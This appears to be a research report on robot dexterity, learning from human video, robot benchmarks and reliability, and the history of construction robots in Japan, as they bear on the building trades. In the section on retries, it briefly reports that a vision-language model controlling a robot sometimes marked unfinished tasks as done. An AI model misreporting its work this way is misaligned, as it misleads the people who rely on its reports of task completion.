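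Goldberg proposes putting robots to work and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, makes parcel-sorting machines. Over four years, they sorted more than 100 million parcels and collected a combined 22 years of data, which the company uses to improve the machines and to teach related skills such as stacking. To make machines reliable enough to sell in the first place, Goldberg combines learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit calculations of how an arm should move.

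A trade would need its own starting point, because data from handling 100 million parcels doesn't show a robot how to join pipes. One of the few candidates close to building work is a wheel loader in Utah, operated by Physical Intelligence's partner Actor, that fills dump trucks commercially with nobody in the cab. But a robot will not learn to wire a socket from a loader's data, and Physical Intelligence thinks robotic construction "requires an entire company".

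### What a million hours of video added

Several laboratories made large gains with video of people within about a year of Goldberg calling video a poor substitute for robot data. Most of them used egocentric video, recorded by a camera on the worker's head, and tracked the hands in three dimensions. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are hard for software to recover from flat images, and Goldberg did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

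In the largest experiment, the Californian company Dyna Robotics (2026) trained a model called Dyna-2 on a million hours of human video before using any robot data. Dyna-2 is a world-action model, which predicts how the scene will look next as well as how the robot should move. Much of what it needs to learn, such as how a towel hangs when someone lifts a corner, is visible in video of people. The company also trained versions on less video, then trained every version on the same robot examples.

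Three similar comparisons varied the human video and kept the later robot training the same. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure tested Helix 2.5, a model for humanoids, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *HuRo* (2026) describes pretraining on human video converted into robot form. *Learning from Failure* (2026) used human video to train robots, which then improved through their own attempts.

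| Experiment | Human video | Measure | Least video | Most video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-2, from topicqueue | 1,000 to 1,000,000 hours | Average score on 14 tasks | 20% | 53% |
| Helix 2.5, from Salvador | None, then Figure's collection | Whole chores completed in unfamiliar homes | 9% | 56% |
| *HuRo* | None, then the full set | Task completion in altered settings | 34.9% | 72.2% |
| *Learning from Failure* | None, then the full set | Success after practice | 52.0% | 85.3% |

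In Figure's test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living room task, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report. Figure had taught the robot the three chores elsewhere, so the test measured transfer to new rooms and objects, not to new chores.

*Learning from Failure* also compared human video with an equal amount of teleoperated robot data. The version that began with human video succeeded in 85.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 61.3 per cent for the robot-data version. Recordings of motor commands are therefore less essential than Goldberg supposed. A likely reason human video did better is that people wearing head cameras handle far more kinds of object than robots in a laboratory do.

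*EgoScale* (2026), a study with more than 20,000 hours of video, found that prediction error fell by a similar amount each time the data grew by the same factor. Dyna-2's average score was 20 per cent with 1,000 hours and rose to 28, 45 and 53 per cent with successive tenfold increases, an average gain of about 11 points. If that continued, 10 million hours, the company's next goal, would bring the score to about 64 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take between 6 and 7 billion hours, about 20 times as much video as there is on YouTube by Goldberg's count. More human video alone is therefore unlikely to make robots reliable. Better data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would have to supply much of the improvement.

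The average is also a poor guide to any single skill. Dyna-2 could not turn the key of a lockbox after training on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 hours of data, but after a million hours it succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Someone tracking only this task would have seen no progress as the data grew a hundredfold, and might have concluded that the method did not work.

Video has narrowed Goldberg's gap. A million hours is 114 years of footage, so if an hour of human video counts as much as an hour of robot data, the shortfall is a factor of about 900 instead of 100,000. Figure says it gathers about 35 minutes of new human data every second. At that rate, it would take about 48 years to collect 100,000 years' worth.

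Most of this footage shows housework. Dyna's million hours include cooking, tidying, folding and assembling, and there is no comparable collection for the trades. The equipment to make one would be cheap. topicqueue describes a head-mounted camera rig with less than $200 of parts. If one in a hundred of the 4.3 million US workers in the five main trades wore one for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 86 million hours annually, using equipment that cost less than $9 million in total. It would probably be harder to persuade tradespeople to help train robots that might replace them, and customers to allow filming in their homes.

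Third-person video would avoid some of these difficulties because so much of it already exists. Le Fil Robotique's *Runway présente Praxis-1, un modèle du monde et d'action pour la robotique* (2026) describes a robot model that learned mostly from such footage. Like all video, though, this footage doesn't record forces.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who has founded several robot companies, argued in September 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn dexterity from video. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and language by using carefully prepared inputs. Speech recognition programs, for example, learned from sound that engineers had processed to keep what listeners need, using methods that came partly from the telephone industry. Nobody has developed a standard way to record, store and play back touch. Since human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks concludes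 that companies training robots on video are collecting the wrong data.

A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to steady pressure, some to changes in pressure, and some to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a person took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With anaesthetised fingertips, the same person dropped a match, failed to pick it up from the table, and took about four times as long to light one.

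The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws. The person eventually lit the match by looking at it and using the sensation that remained in the rest of the hand and arm. Fingertip sensation made the task faster and more dependable, but was not necessary. However, this person had years of experience handling matches with normal sensation, which a robot trained on video does not have.

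Roboticists who build humanoids accept part of the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged that VLAs basically learn to move between positions, and said her team was surprised by how much this approach could do. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, thought useful autonomous humanoids would need to control force explicitly, although many individual tasks would not require it. Moving slowly helps in the meantime, because a robot that approaches an object gently can correct its position before it pushes too hard.

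Teleoperated data also contains more information about force than Brooks's account suggests. Physical Intelligence uses a common type of controller that pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. If it adds 2 newtons for every millimetre, an operator who aims 5 millimetres below a tabletop makes the robot press on the table with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. The recording includes both the target and the actual position, so a model can learn to press by aiming past the surface. Video of a human hand doesn't contain this pair of positions, so Brooks's criticism applies mainly to video.

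Results since Brooks's essay partly contradict it. To show how much robots couldn't do, Brooks had cited Holson's list of 15 chores that any eight-year-old can do. Three months later, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model that could do several of them. Dyna Robotics taught a pair of five-fingered hands to twist open a bottle cap with less than 15 minutes of robot data. Brooks expected the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away, and that forecast now looks too pessimistic about what robots can learn without touch.

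The objection is still strong for work where the important contact is out of sight. A camera can show whether a towel is flat, but a carpenter hanging a door in a crooked frame feels where it binds, often at a point the door hides.

### Current robot hands

Some artificial fingertips are already very sensitive. The most precise use a small camera behind a soft surface to measure how the surface deforms. CACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI* compares such devices with human hands. The table adds Brooks's count of touch sensors and figures for joints from *The Hands Problem in Humanoid Robotics*, an article in the DROIDS! newsletter.

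| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Independent movements | More than 20, with the wrist | One in a simple gripper, about 20 in an advanced research hand |
| Fine detail at the fingertip | Two points about 3 mm apart | Surface shapes of 0.03 to 0.1 mm |
| Sensitivity to force | Notices a change of about 0.16 newtons at 1 newton | Typical error of about 0.026 newtons, in good conditions |
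| Strength | About 70 newtons when pinching with the fingertips | A few dozen newtons per fingertip |
| Coverage | About 17,000 touch sensors across the hand | Good fingertips, but no durable skin for a whole hand |

The figures for fine detail overstate how well robots compare with people. The human figure is for telling two still points apart, but people can feel much finer textures by moving a finger across them. The robot figure is for reconstructing a shape from an image. Even so, sensing at a single fingertip is now a smaller obstacle than fitting good sensing, strong motors and many joints into a durable device the size of a hand, which engineers have yet to do.

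Durability is the largest gap for the trades. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use. Most factory robots use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Shadow Robot's *Why Your Industry Needs Dexterity, Not Humanoids* explains that a human-like hand needs dozens of tiny motors packed into a very small space, where they often overheat, break or turn out too weak. The company makes robot hands, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but it also has experience of what breaks. On building sites, robot hands would also have to withstand grit, water and knocks.

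Price has become less of an obstacle, at least for research. In 2023 a team at Carnegie Mellon University published the design of the LEAP Hand, a robot hand with 16 joints and about $2,000 of parts. That price covers motors and plastic but not touch sensors, and the hand isn't built to withstand years of hard use.

A robot doing trade work may not need a human-like hand for every task. It can hold a power tool, which supplies the torque, and it can swap its gripper for a driver or a pipe cutter. A human-like hand matters most for handling small or flexible parts and for reaching into spaces too tight for a specialized tool.

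### The teleoperation test

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, thinks that blaming the hardware is making excuses. He told Quanta Magazine that existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person controls them remotely. If a person can do a job through a robot's crude gripper, then the robot could do it on its own with better control.

The test works best with three success rates: a person using bare hands, a person operating the robot, and a model operating the same robot. The difference between the first two shows how much the hardware and remote controls reduce success, and the difference between the last two shows how much the model still has to learn.

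Ai and colleagues compared human operators with a model at folding shirts using industrial robot arms. The ten operators were very experienced, with an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had tried this task on these arms. The model had no examples of it either. The operators succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts and the model in 80 per cent. On a score that gave credit for partial progress, the operators got 90.9 and the model 85.6.

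Tedrake argued that control lagged behind hardware, but on this task control had nearly caught up. Most adults can fold a shirt by hand almost every time, so most of the remaining shortfall comes from the gripper, the remote controls, or the operators' unfamiliarity with the arms. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes. With practice, the operators would probably score higher, and the model might then fall behind again.

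A pass is more informative than a failure, because an operator who fails may have an inadequate robot hand or may be unable to feel what it is touching. Holson notes that remote controls typically give no sense of touch and little feedback about force, and allow little finger control beyond opening and closing. A model using data from good fingertip sensors could in principle do better than the operator. The operator also has to work at a reasonable speed, since taking three hours to fit a tap by remote control shows that the hand can do the job but not that anybody would pay for it.

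The published comparison is about shirts, but a laboratory could apply the same test to the trades without waiting for better models. It could ask experienced plumbers to assemble pipe by controlling a robot, and record how often the joints held. If they usually held, that would mean training data was the main thing missing.

### Screws, pipe and cable

Neither the π0.7 tests nor Figure's home trials included driving screws, fitting pipe or pulling cable. The evidence for these actions comes from similar ones, and it is stronger for some than for others.

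Factory machines have driven screws for decades, but a robot on a building site has to find the spot, line up the driver and stop at the right moment. Dyna-2's success with the lockbox key is relevant because the robot had to line up a small metal part, insert it and turn it. But a key meets much the same resistance every time, while a screw in old wood may grip, spin freely or start to split the board. The first sign is often a change in resistance, which a powered driver can measure through its motor, so driving screws may depend more on a sensor in the tool than on a sensitive hand.

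Fitting threaded pipe is harder than the bottle-cap result suggests. Opening a cap means undoing threads that already fit together. A plumber has to start them straight, because if the pipe is slightly tilted, the threads cut across each other and the joint leaks. People usually feel the misalignment within the first turn. A robot could also finish the joint but do it badly. Dyna Robotics reports that its old and new models both completed 99.9 per cent of tasks in one evaluation, but that the new model's work passed the quality check 1.55 times as often. Poor work matters more in plumbing than in napkin folding, because a joint that leaks inside a wall can ruin the ceiling below.

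Cable is flexible, like the towels and shirts that robots now fold, so some of that skill should carry over to stripping, bending and arranging it in an open box. Pulling it through a wall is different because most of the cable is out of sight. If it snags, the electrician feels the pull stiffen and stops before the insulation tears. Almost none of this would show up on cameras outside the wall or in a million hours of head-mounted video. But the force is easy to measure. Electricians already pull heavy cable with powered winches that have tension gauges, and a robot could use the same reading.

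## What robot benchmarks measure, and how reliable robots are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Robot makers usually report results on tasks they choose themselves, so shared benchmarks are the main way to compare robots. They are a weaker guide to whether a robot could do a plumber's job, because most consist of short tasks at a table or in a simulator, and after a failure somebody resets everything and tries again.

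### Epoch AI's assessment

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated 14 tasks on a five-level scale for the research group Epoch AI. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new objects and places. They counted only autonomous robots, which excludes scripted factory arms and teleoperated machines.

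| Level | Meaning | Tasks, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
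| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the skills in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or under restrictions | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; working underwater without handling anything |

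The list includes no building trades, but a few of its tasks are similar. Their ratings depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined success. To pass at furniture assembly, a robot had to build a model it had never trained on, take no more than four times as long as a person, and produce something sturdy. The nearest attempt they found was a robot at Berkeley that held planks in place while a person drove the screws.

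The cable task required a robot to connect three kinds of cable inside a cramped computer case so that the computer would start. No robot had tried it. The battery maker CATL claimed that humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability, but those sockets are easy to reach. Robots had turned a key in one lockbox and one door, taking about five times as long as a person, and nobody had shown the same robot opening a different lock.

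Warehouse picking robots were in commercial use because companies can arrange a warehouse around them. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that these robots succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, possibly 99.9 per cent. When Amazon's Vulcan arm can't handle an item, it calls a person to help.

Rivière and Denain concluded that the main obstacle is transfer, and that speed matters less. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. Those hours only let a robot match a person on an eight-hour shift if it takes no more than two and a half times as long. A robot that takes ten times as long would do two hours' worth of human work a day.

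### Ratings that later results have overtaken

Furniture assembly has moved up at least one level. *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a pair of robot arms to assemble full-size IKEA furniture. The robot completed a small side table in 93 per cent of attempts and a chair, which has more parts, in 40 per cent. Both results go far beyond holding planks. But the robot had trained on these pieces of furniture, and every part started within 3 centimetres of its expected position. Magnets replaced the screws and pulled each joint together once the parts came within about a centimetre. This result belongs under "significant limits in lab", because it doesn't meet Epoch AI's requirement that the furniture be unfamiliar to the robot and sturdy enough to use.

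Past demonstrations are also a reason for caution. In 2018 a robot in Singapore put together the frame of an IKEA chair in 20 minutes and 19 seconds, according to Fortune (2018), but only after researchers had told it how the pieces fit. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Continue Attempting to Master Ikea Furniture Assembly* described the robot as working "autonomously(ish)". Eight years later, screws were still too hard to include in the IKEA tests.

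Other robots have made progress on the screws. *8个机器人“指尖冠军”出炉 灵巧手比拼0.1毫米的精细* (2026), a 北京日报 newspaper report on the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, describes a contest in assembling parts with a power tool. The winning robot worked without an operator. It lined up the driver with the screw head to within 0.1 millimetres, adjusted the torque as it tightened, and checked for crooked screws. The lighting in the hall had interfered with its vision in the qualifying round, so the team collected more data and retrained it before the final.

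Fully autonomous teams won four of the eight hand events, but not nailing or connecting cables. Autonomous runs counted twice as much as teleoperated ones, according to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026). People controlling robots remotely were therefore still well ahead in both events, and the cable rating looks right.

The rating for inserting small objects is also still accurate. Dyna-2 succeeded with a lockbox key 90 per cent of the time, which is more reliable than what Rivière and Denain found, but Rivière and Denain's test requires unfamiliar keys. The rating for sorting packages is out of date, since Pei lists parcel sorting in logistics centres among the jobs that robots with dexterous hands already do.

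Boston Dynamics's Stretch warehouse robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). If their reliability is in the range that roboticists gave Epoch AI, they would still fail on between 800 and 8,000 boxes a week. A warehouse can tolerate that because a dropped box rarely does much harm.

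### Simulated tests

Simulation lets researchers run thousands of attempts without wearing out a robot. In LIBERO, one of the most widely used benchmark suites, a simulated arm follows short instructions to move or operate household objects. Pei reports a score of 98.1 per cent across its 130 tasks. When scores are this high, a suite is no longer much use for comparing the leading models.

It is also weak evidence of how well robots do harder handwork. *DexVerse* (2026) has 100 simulated tasks for robot hands with many joints, including tool use. It tests four well-known methods on 19 of them, and Pei describes near-universal failure on those that needed fine contact. On HandsOn, another new suite, a leading general-purpose model scored 5.2 per cent without extra training.

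BEHAVIOR-1K comes closer to testing whole jobs. It simulates a thousand household activities, many of which require a robot to move around a home and handle objects. Scores for household work are much lower than those on LIBERO. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that robots fail roughly 88 per cent of household tasks, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Figure's score of 56 per cent on three chores in unfamiliar homes suggests that the best robots have since improved, although three chores are a much narrower test.

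Besides modelling contact poorly, simulators leave out sensor noise and pose unrealistically clean problems, as a robotics researcher's essay, *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, points out. For example, a simulated camera doesn't get plaster dust on its lens. The essay also notes that there are enough benchmark suites that developers can pick the ones on which their model does best.

A model's thinking time can also affect its score. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests tasks that a robot must complete before an opportunity passes. An agent based on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0 per cent in real time. When the test counted only a hundredth of its thinking time, it scored 46.1 per cent. Human operators working in real time scored 85.4 per cent. A robot could pause to think during much trade work, but not while a sheet of plasterboard is slipping.

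### Tests on real robots

RoboArena compares models on physical robots in different laboratories. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two models on the same kind of arm, and judges which did better. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) collected more than 600 of these paired trials at seven institutions and found that the trials ranked models more accurately than conventional tests at a single site.

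A ranking doesn't show how often the leader succeeds, because one model comes first even if all of them fail most of the time. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes the order at the top as unsettled by mid-2026. A model from the Chinese startup Spirit was competing for first place on the basis of few trials, and Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 was still doing well on some leaderboards. Most RoboArena tasks involve one arm picking things up and putting them down. The tasks are valuable for testing models in unfamiliar rooms, though these rooms are laboratories.

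Assembly tests come closer to the trades. NIST, the US standards institute, designs task boards on which a robot inserts pegs and connectors, turns nuts and routes cables. Every laboratory can use the same parts, which makes results repeatable but leaves out problems such as a carpenter's frame that has moved. FurnitureBench tests assembly with scaled-down furniture. Neither test has a single current score that covers all of its tasks. The nearest equivalent at full size is the 93 and 40 per cent from Ma and colleagues, who used FurnitureBench's method for checking whether a part is in place.

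Holson's Robot Olympics is a list of 15 chores, including buttoning a shirt and opening a door with a key. Holson expected the hardest chores to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson then lowered his estimate of the wait for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

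A chore counted as complete in this contest if the robot did it successfully on video. Rivière and Denain put Physical Intelligence's average success rate on the tasks at about 52 per cent. Holson warned that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock.

DexBench (2026) starts from what employers need. *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (Ryu, Ahn and Cho) reports that the benchmark's developers, at the robotics company RLWRLD, reduced thousands of jobs in factories, logistics and services to 18 basic tasks and about 80 typical cases. They classify each task by how hard the object is to perceive and control, and by the kind of skill required. The skills include sensing force when a camera can't see the part, and recovering when a first try fails. Both skills matter in the trades, but the developers have announced the framework without scores,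 and they did not study construction.

Competitions add some pressure that benchmarks lack. At the ICRA robotics conference in 2026, 48 teams attempted three industrial tasks on real robots, including loading bottles and sorting parcels. Only one team got full marks on any task, according to 智东西's *ICRA真机挑战赛唯一满分，一支中国具身新团队浮出水面* (2026). Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a 38-team contest in tidying, folding and laundry, held in a Beijing flat. Partway through, the robot had to stop, bring in a parcel and resume its work. If a human helped at any point, the whole run counted for half as much.

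The rules of the Humanoid IKEA Assembly Challenge, planned for a conference in Pittsburgh, show what its organisers thought humanoids could manage in 2026. The organisers chose a children's table with legs that twist on by hand, so that fasteners would not be the obstacle, and promised teams an exact simulation of the scene in advance.

None of these tests requires a robot to work on a ladder, find a fault behind a wall, or carry on with a job after making a bad cut that it can't undo. Some of this would be easy to add. For example, a task board could have a loose wire hidden behind a panel, and the test could score the diagnosis as well as the repair.

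### Measuring transfer

Transfer can be measured as the difference between a robot's success rate on the objects, places and tasks in its training data and its success rate on new ones. Pei recommends separate tests for new objects, new tasks, new places and new robots, because success at one doesn't imply success at another. For a plumbing robot, the tests could involve an unfamiliar brand of tap, a type of joint it had never made, a different house and a replacement arm.

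Another measure of transfer is how much preparation a new task needs. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* gives results for two small amounts of preparation. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) gives the company's figure for an earlier model with more preparation. Pei reports a test of another company's model, Liber-0, with no preparation.

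| Preparation for the task | Average success | Model and source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36%, or 10.5% on tasks with several steps | Liber-0, from Pei |
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% | GEN-1.5, from Generalist AI |
| Five minutes of demonstrations | 83% | GEN-1.5, from Generalist AI |
| About an hour of robot data | 99%, on selected tasks | GEN-1, from The Robot Report and Pei |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a single trend, and the GEN-1.5 tasks were short and simple. But they suggest that how much of a burden training is depends on how often a task comes up. An hour of training is trivial for a joint that a plumber makes in every house, but it would add a lot of work to a one-off repair, and old buildings need many of those.

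### A job of 100 steps

A robot with a high success rate on single tasks can still do poorly on whole jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and any failure ruins the job. The robot then has a 37 per cent chance of finishing (0.99 to the power of 100). If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

A robot can also reach 90 per cent by repairing its mistakes. If it notices and fixes nine in ten of its errors, then only one step in a thousand ends in a lasting failure, even though one in a hundred goes wrong at first. In general, if *p* is the chance of getting a step right, *r* the share of errors that the robot repairs, and *n* the number of steps, then:

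chance of finishing = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

For 100 steps, this gives:

| Success per step | No repairs | Half of errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

In this formula, cutting the number of errors tenfold has the same effect as cutting the share left unrepaired tenfold. Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy, and it may be easier to improve. A plumber who makes 100 joints doesn't need to get every one right the first time, because a pressure test will show a leak before anyone closes the wall. A robot could use the same test. Electricians can likewise check their work with circuit testers, and carpenters with levels.

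Without a test like this, robots are often bad at detecting their own errors. In simulation, Ma and colleagues kept the model that moved the arms and changed only how the system decided that a step was complete. When GPT-6 Astra judged this from images once a second, the robot finished 6 per cent of assemblies. When the simulator supplied the right answer, it finished 79 per cent. A version that had learned to estimate its own progress finished 80 per cent.

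Retries help when the robot can detect a failure. Pei describes a system that checked its work, retried when needed, and succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in places it had not trained in. But extra time can also lower the success rate. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found that robots sometimes completed a task and then undid it before the test ended. In *MotorMind* (2026), which used general vision-language models to control a robot, raising the time limit from 5 minutes to 15 cut average success from 66.7 to 50 per cent. In some of MotorMind's failures, the model marked an unfinished task as done.

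Many benchmarks give no credit for recovering from a mistake. The furniture simulation, for example, ended each attempt at the first failed step. *DexArena* (2026) at least scores its 10 long tasks as wholes and as 30 separate stages, so researchers can see how much the success rate drops when a robot has to combine the stages.

The formula assumes that one error doesn't make the next more likely, which is false if a crooked first joint throws off everything attached to it. It also assumes that errors are repairable. Suppose that 10 of the 100 steps are cuts that the robot can't undo, and that it repairs nine in ten errors on the rest. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of finishing is 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the robot could also repair nine in ten cutting errors. The 10 cuts cause about half of the failures, so the robot should check its measurements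 before each one, as a human carpenter does.

A robot can also call a person when it fails at a step. If it succeeded at 99 per cent of steps, it would need help about once per 100-step job. For a kitchen robot at busy times, Pei proposes a limit of about one human takeover an hour, along with a success rate above 95 per cent, the minimum that food-service operators typically expect. A building robot that met the same takeover limit could be useful well before it could work alone, if somebody was near enough to help.

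Small tests can't establish the reliability that long jobs require. Pei notes that studies of dexterous robots typically run 10 to 20 trials for each condition. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 20 successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86 per cent. If each step succeeded at that rate, a robot that couldn't recover from a failed step would finish a 100-step job about three times in ten million. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent takes about 300 consecutive successes, and 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000.

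Commercial use can provide large numbers of trials. Dyna Robotics's machines folded more than 200,000 towels for laundry customers in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check, according to Rivière and Denain. That is much stronger evidence of reliability than 20 successes in 20 attempts, but it only covers folding towels.

### Time horizons for robots

Software agents have a widely used measure of progress that robots lack, the 50 per cent time horizon. The evaluation group METR defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that an AI model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure beyond software, but driving was the only physical work for which it reported a trend.

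METR estimated the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software from the average time between driver takeovers. If failures come at a constant rate, the horizon is that average multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. A car whose driver took over every 100 minutes on average would have a horizon of 69 minutes. METR found that Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months. Its data came partly from drivers' own reports, and it thought Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. METR also collected data on RLBench, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, but left a task-by-task analysis for future work.

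One partial equivalent in robotics is the simulated benchmark CALVIN. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the robot receives chains of instructions and is scored on the average number it completes per chain before its first error. A robot that got each instruction right 90 per cent of the time would average 3.7 on chains of five. However, the score counts instructions and can't exceed the length of the chain.

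The furniture results allow a rough calculation of the robot's horizon in robot time. The demonstrations last about 65 seconds for the side table, where the success rate is 93 per cent, and 155 seconds for the chair, where it is 40 per cent. If failures came at a constant rate, the horizon would be about ten minutes for the table and two minutes for the chair. No single number describes the robot well, because these horizons differ by a factor of five.

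Companies' longest runs are even harder to interpret. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reported that Figure's humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions, and that the company called this the longest and most complex task a humanoid had done autonomously. A robot that didn't repair its errors would have to get each action right 98.9 per cent of the time to finish such a run half the time, and one video can't show whether Figure's robot is that reliable. Dyna Robotics's earlier model folded napkins for 24 hours without help, but each napkin took less than two minutes, so the run showed that the model could keep repeating a short task.

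METR warns against using time horizons where longer tasks aren't reliably harder, and manual work may be such a case. Sweeping a floor, for example, takes much longer than turning a key but needs far less skill and precision. For the trades, a robot's average working time between human interventions would probably be a more useful measure, if companies reported it separately for each kind of job and only for buildings new to the robot.

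## Robots on building sites: what has been deployed

Contractors have tried robots on building sites since the early 1980s. Their experience covers things that benchmarks leave out, such as how long a machine takes to set up, how many people have to work around it, and whether the contractor used it again on the next job.

### Japan's first construction robots

Construction robots first appeared in Japan, where a few very large contractors paid for their own research and skilled building workers were already scarce. Potter (2021), in *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*, dates the first one, a fireproofing sprayer called the SSR-1, to 1983. By the 1990s Japanese companies had developed more than 100 types of single-task construction robot, for jobs such as smoothing concrete, welding and inspecting tiles.

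*Research & Development on Robotic Systems for Assembly and Finishing work* (Ueno, Kajioka and colleagues, 1988) reported results from using four machines made by the contractor Shimizu on building sites.

| Machine | Job | Result | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mighty Shackle Ace | Releasing a crane's clamp from a steel column | About 16 seconds instead of several minutes | Attaching the clamp |
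| FLATKN | Trowelling concrete floors | 600 to 700 square metres a day, four to five times the efficiency of hand work | Two operators, steering by radio |
| CFR-1 | Lifting ceiling panels into place | 50 per cent more efficient, with no scaffolding | Screwing in every panel |
| SSR-3 | Spraying fireproofing on steel beams | A surface almost as good as a skilled worker's | Entering the dimensions of each beam |

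The trowelling robot had finished more than 60,000 square metres in under a year, equivalent to about 90 days' work. Operators steered it because wet concrete hardens unevenly and its hardness was difficult to measure. The ceiling robot bore the weight of the 13.5-kilogram panels, but workers still had to fasten them. The crane clamp, which is hardly a robot, had been used on more than 40 sites. Ueno and colleagues accepted that simple machines were more practical for the time being.

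*Application of Robots to the Construction Sites* (Miyaguchi, 2021), a review for the contractor Takenaka, counts more than 160 types of robot that the Japanese construction industry developed between 1980 and 2000. Hardly any came into wide use. Engineers had tried to replace a skilled worker's whole sequence of tasks, so the robots became large and heavy, and workers spent extra time moving and installing them. The robots also trailed power and control cables, needed a dedicated operator, and cost a lot to build and run.

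Potter adds that the robots got in other people's way. Workers had to keep a safe distance from them, and a robot that finished its task sooner often just moved the delay to the next task.

In the mid-1990s, Kameda, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 85 developers at 16 companies for *Study on Development and Utilization of Construction Robots*. While 62 per cent were mostly satisfied with the robot they had made, 53 per cent were dissatisfied with how much it was used. The most common explanations were that it saved too little money (27 per cent) and that it suited only large buildings (21 per cent). The survey concentrated on 12 kinds of robot in relatively wide use, so the typical construction robot probably did worse.

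### Factories on top of skyscrapers

The contractors then tried rearranging the whole site to suit the machines. Obayashi, another large contractor, had found that automating one part of the work did not raise productivity enough, according to *Automated construction system for high rise reinforced concrete buildings*. Obayashi and its rivals began to put a covered factory on top of each building as it rose. Automatic hoists and overhead cranes moved prefabricated parts into position, and in the steel-framed versions robots welded the columns. When a floor was finished, jacks lifted the factory one storey and work began on the next floor.

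Potter reports labour savings of between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the task, and at least 60 uses of these systems. The best breakdown of where the savings came from is for Big Canopy, Obayashi's system for concrete towers. Furuya, Shiokawa and colleagues (2000), in *Present Circumstances of an Automated Construction System for High-Rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings*, compared the labour needed per square metre of structural frame:

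| Method | Labour (conventional = 100) |
|---|---|
| Conventional construction | 100 |
| Systematised formwork (reusable moulds for concrete) | 72.9 |
| Factory-made concrete parts, two tower cranes | 38.6 |
| Factory-made concrete parts, Big Canopy | 20.0 to 26.0 |

Big Canopy needed a quarter of the labour of conventional construction, though Potter mistakenly gives this as the comparison with a more traditional system of factory-made parts. Compared with using the same kind of parts and ordinary cranes, it needed between half and two-thirds of the labour. About four-fifths of the total saving came from making the parts in a factory, which a contractor could do without the canopy. The figures cover only the frame, not the wiring, plumbing and carpentry inside it.

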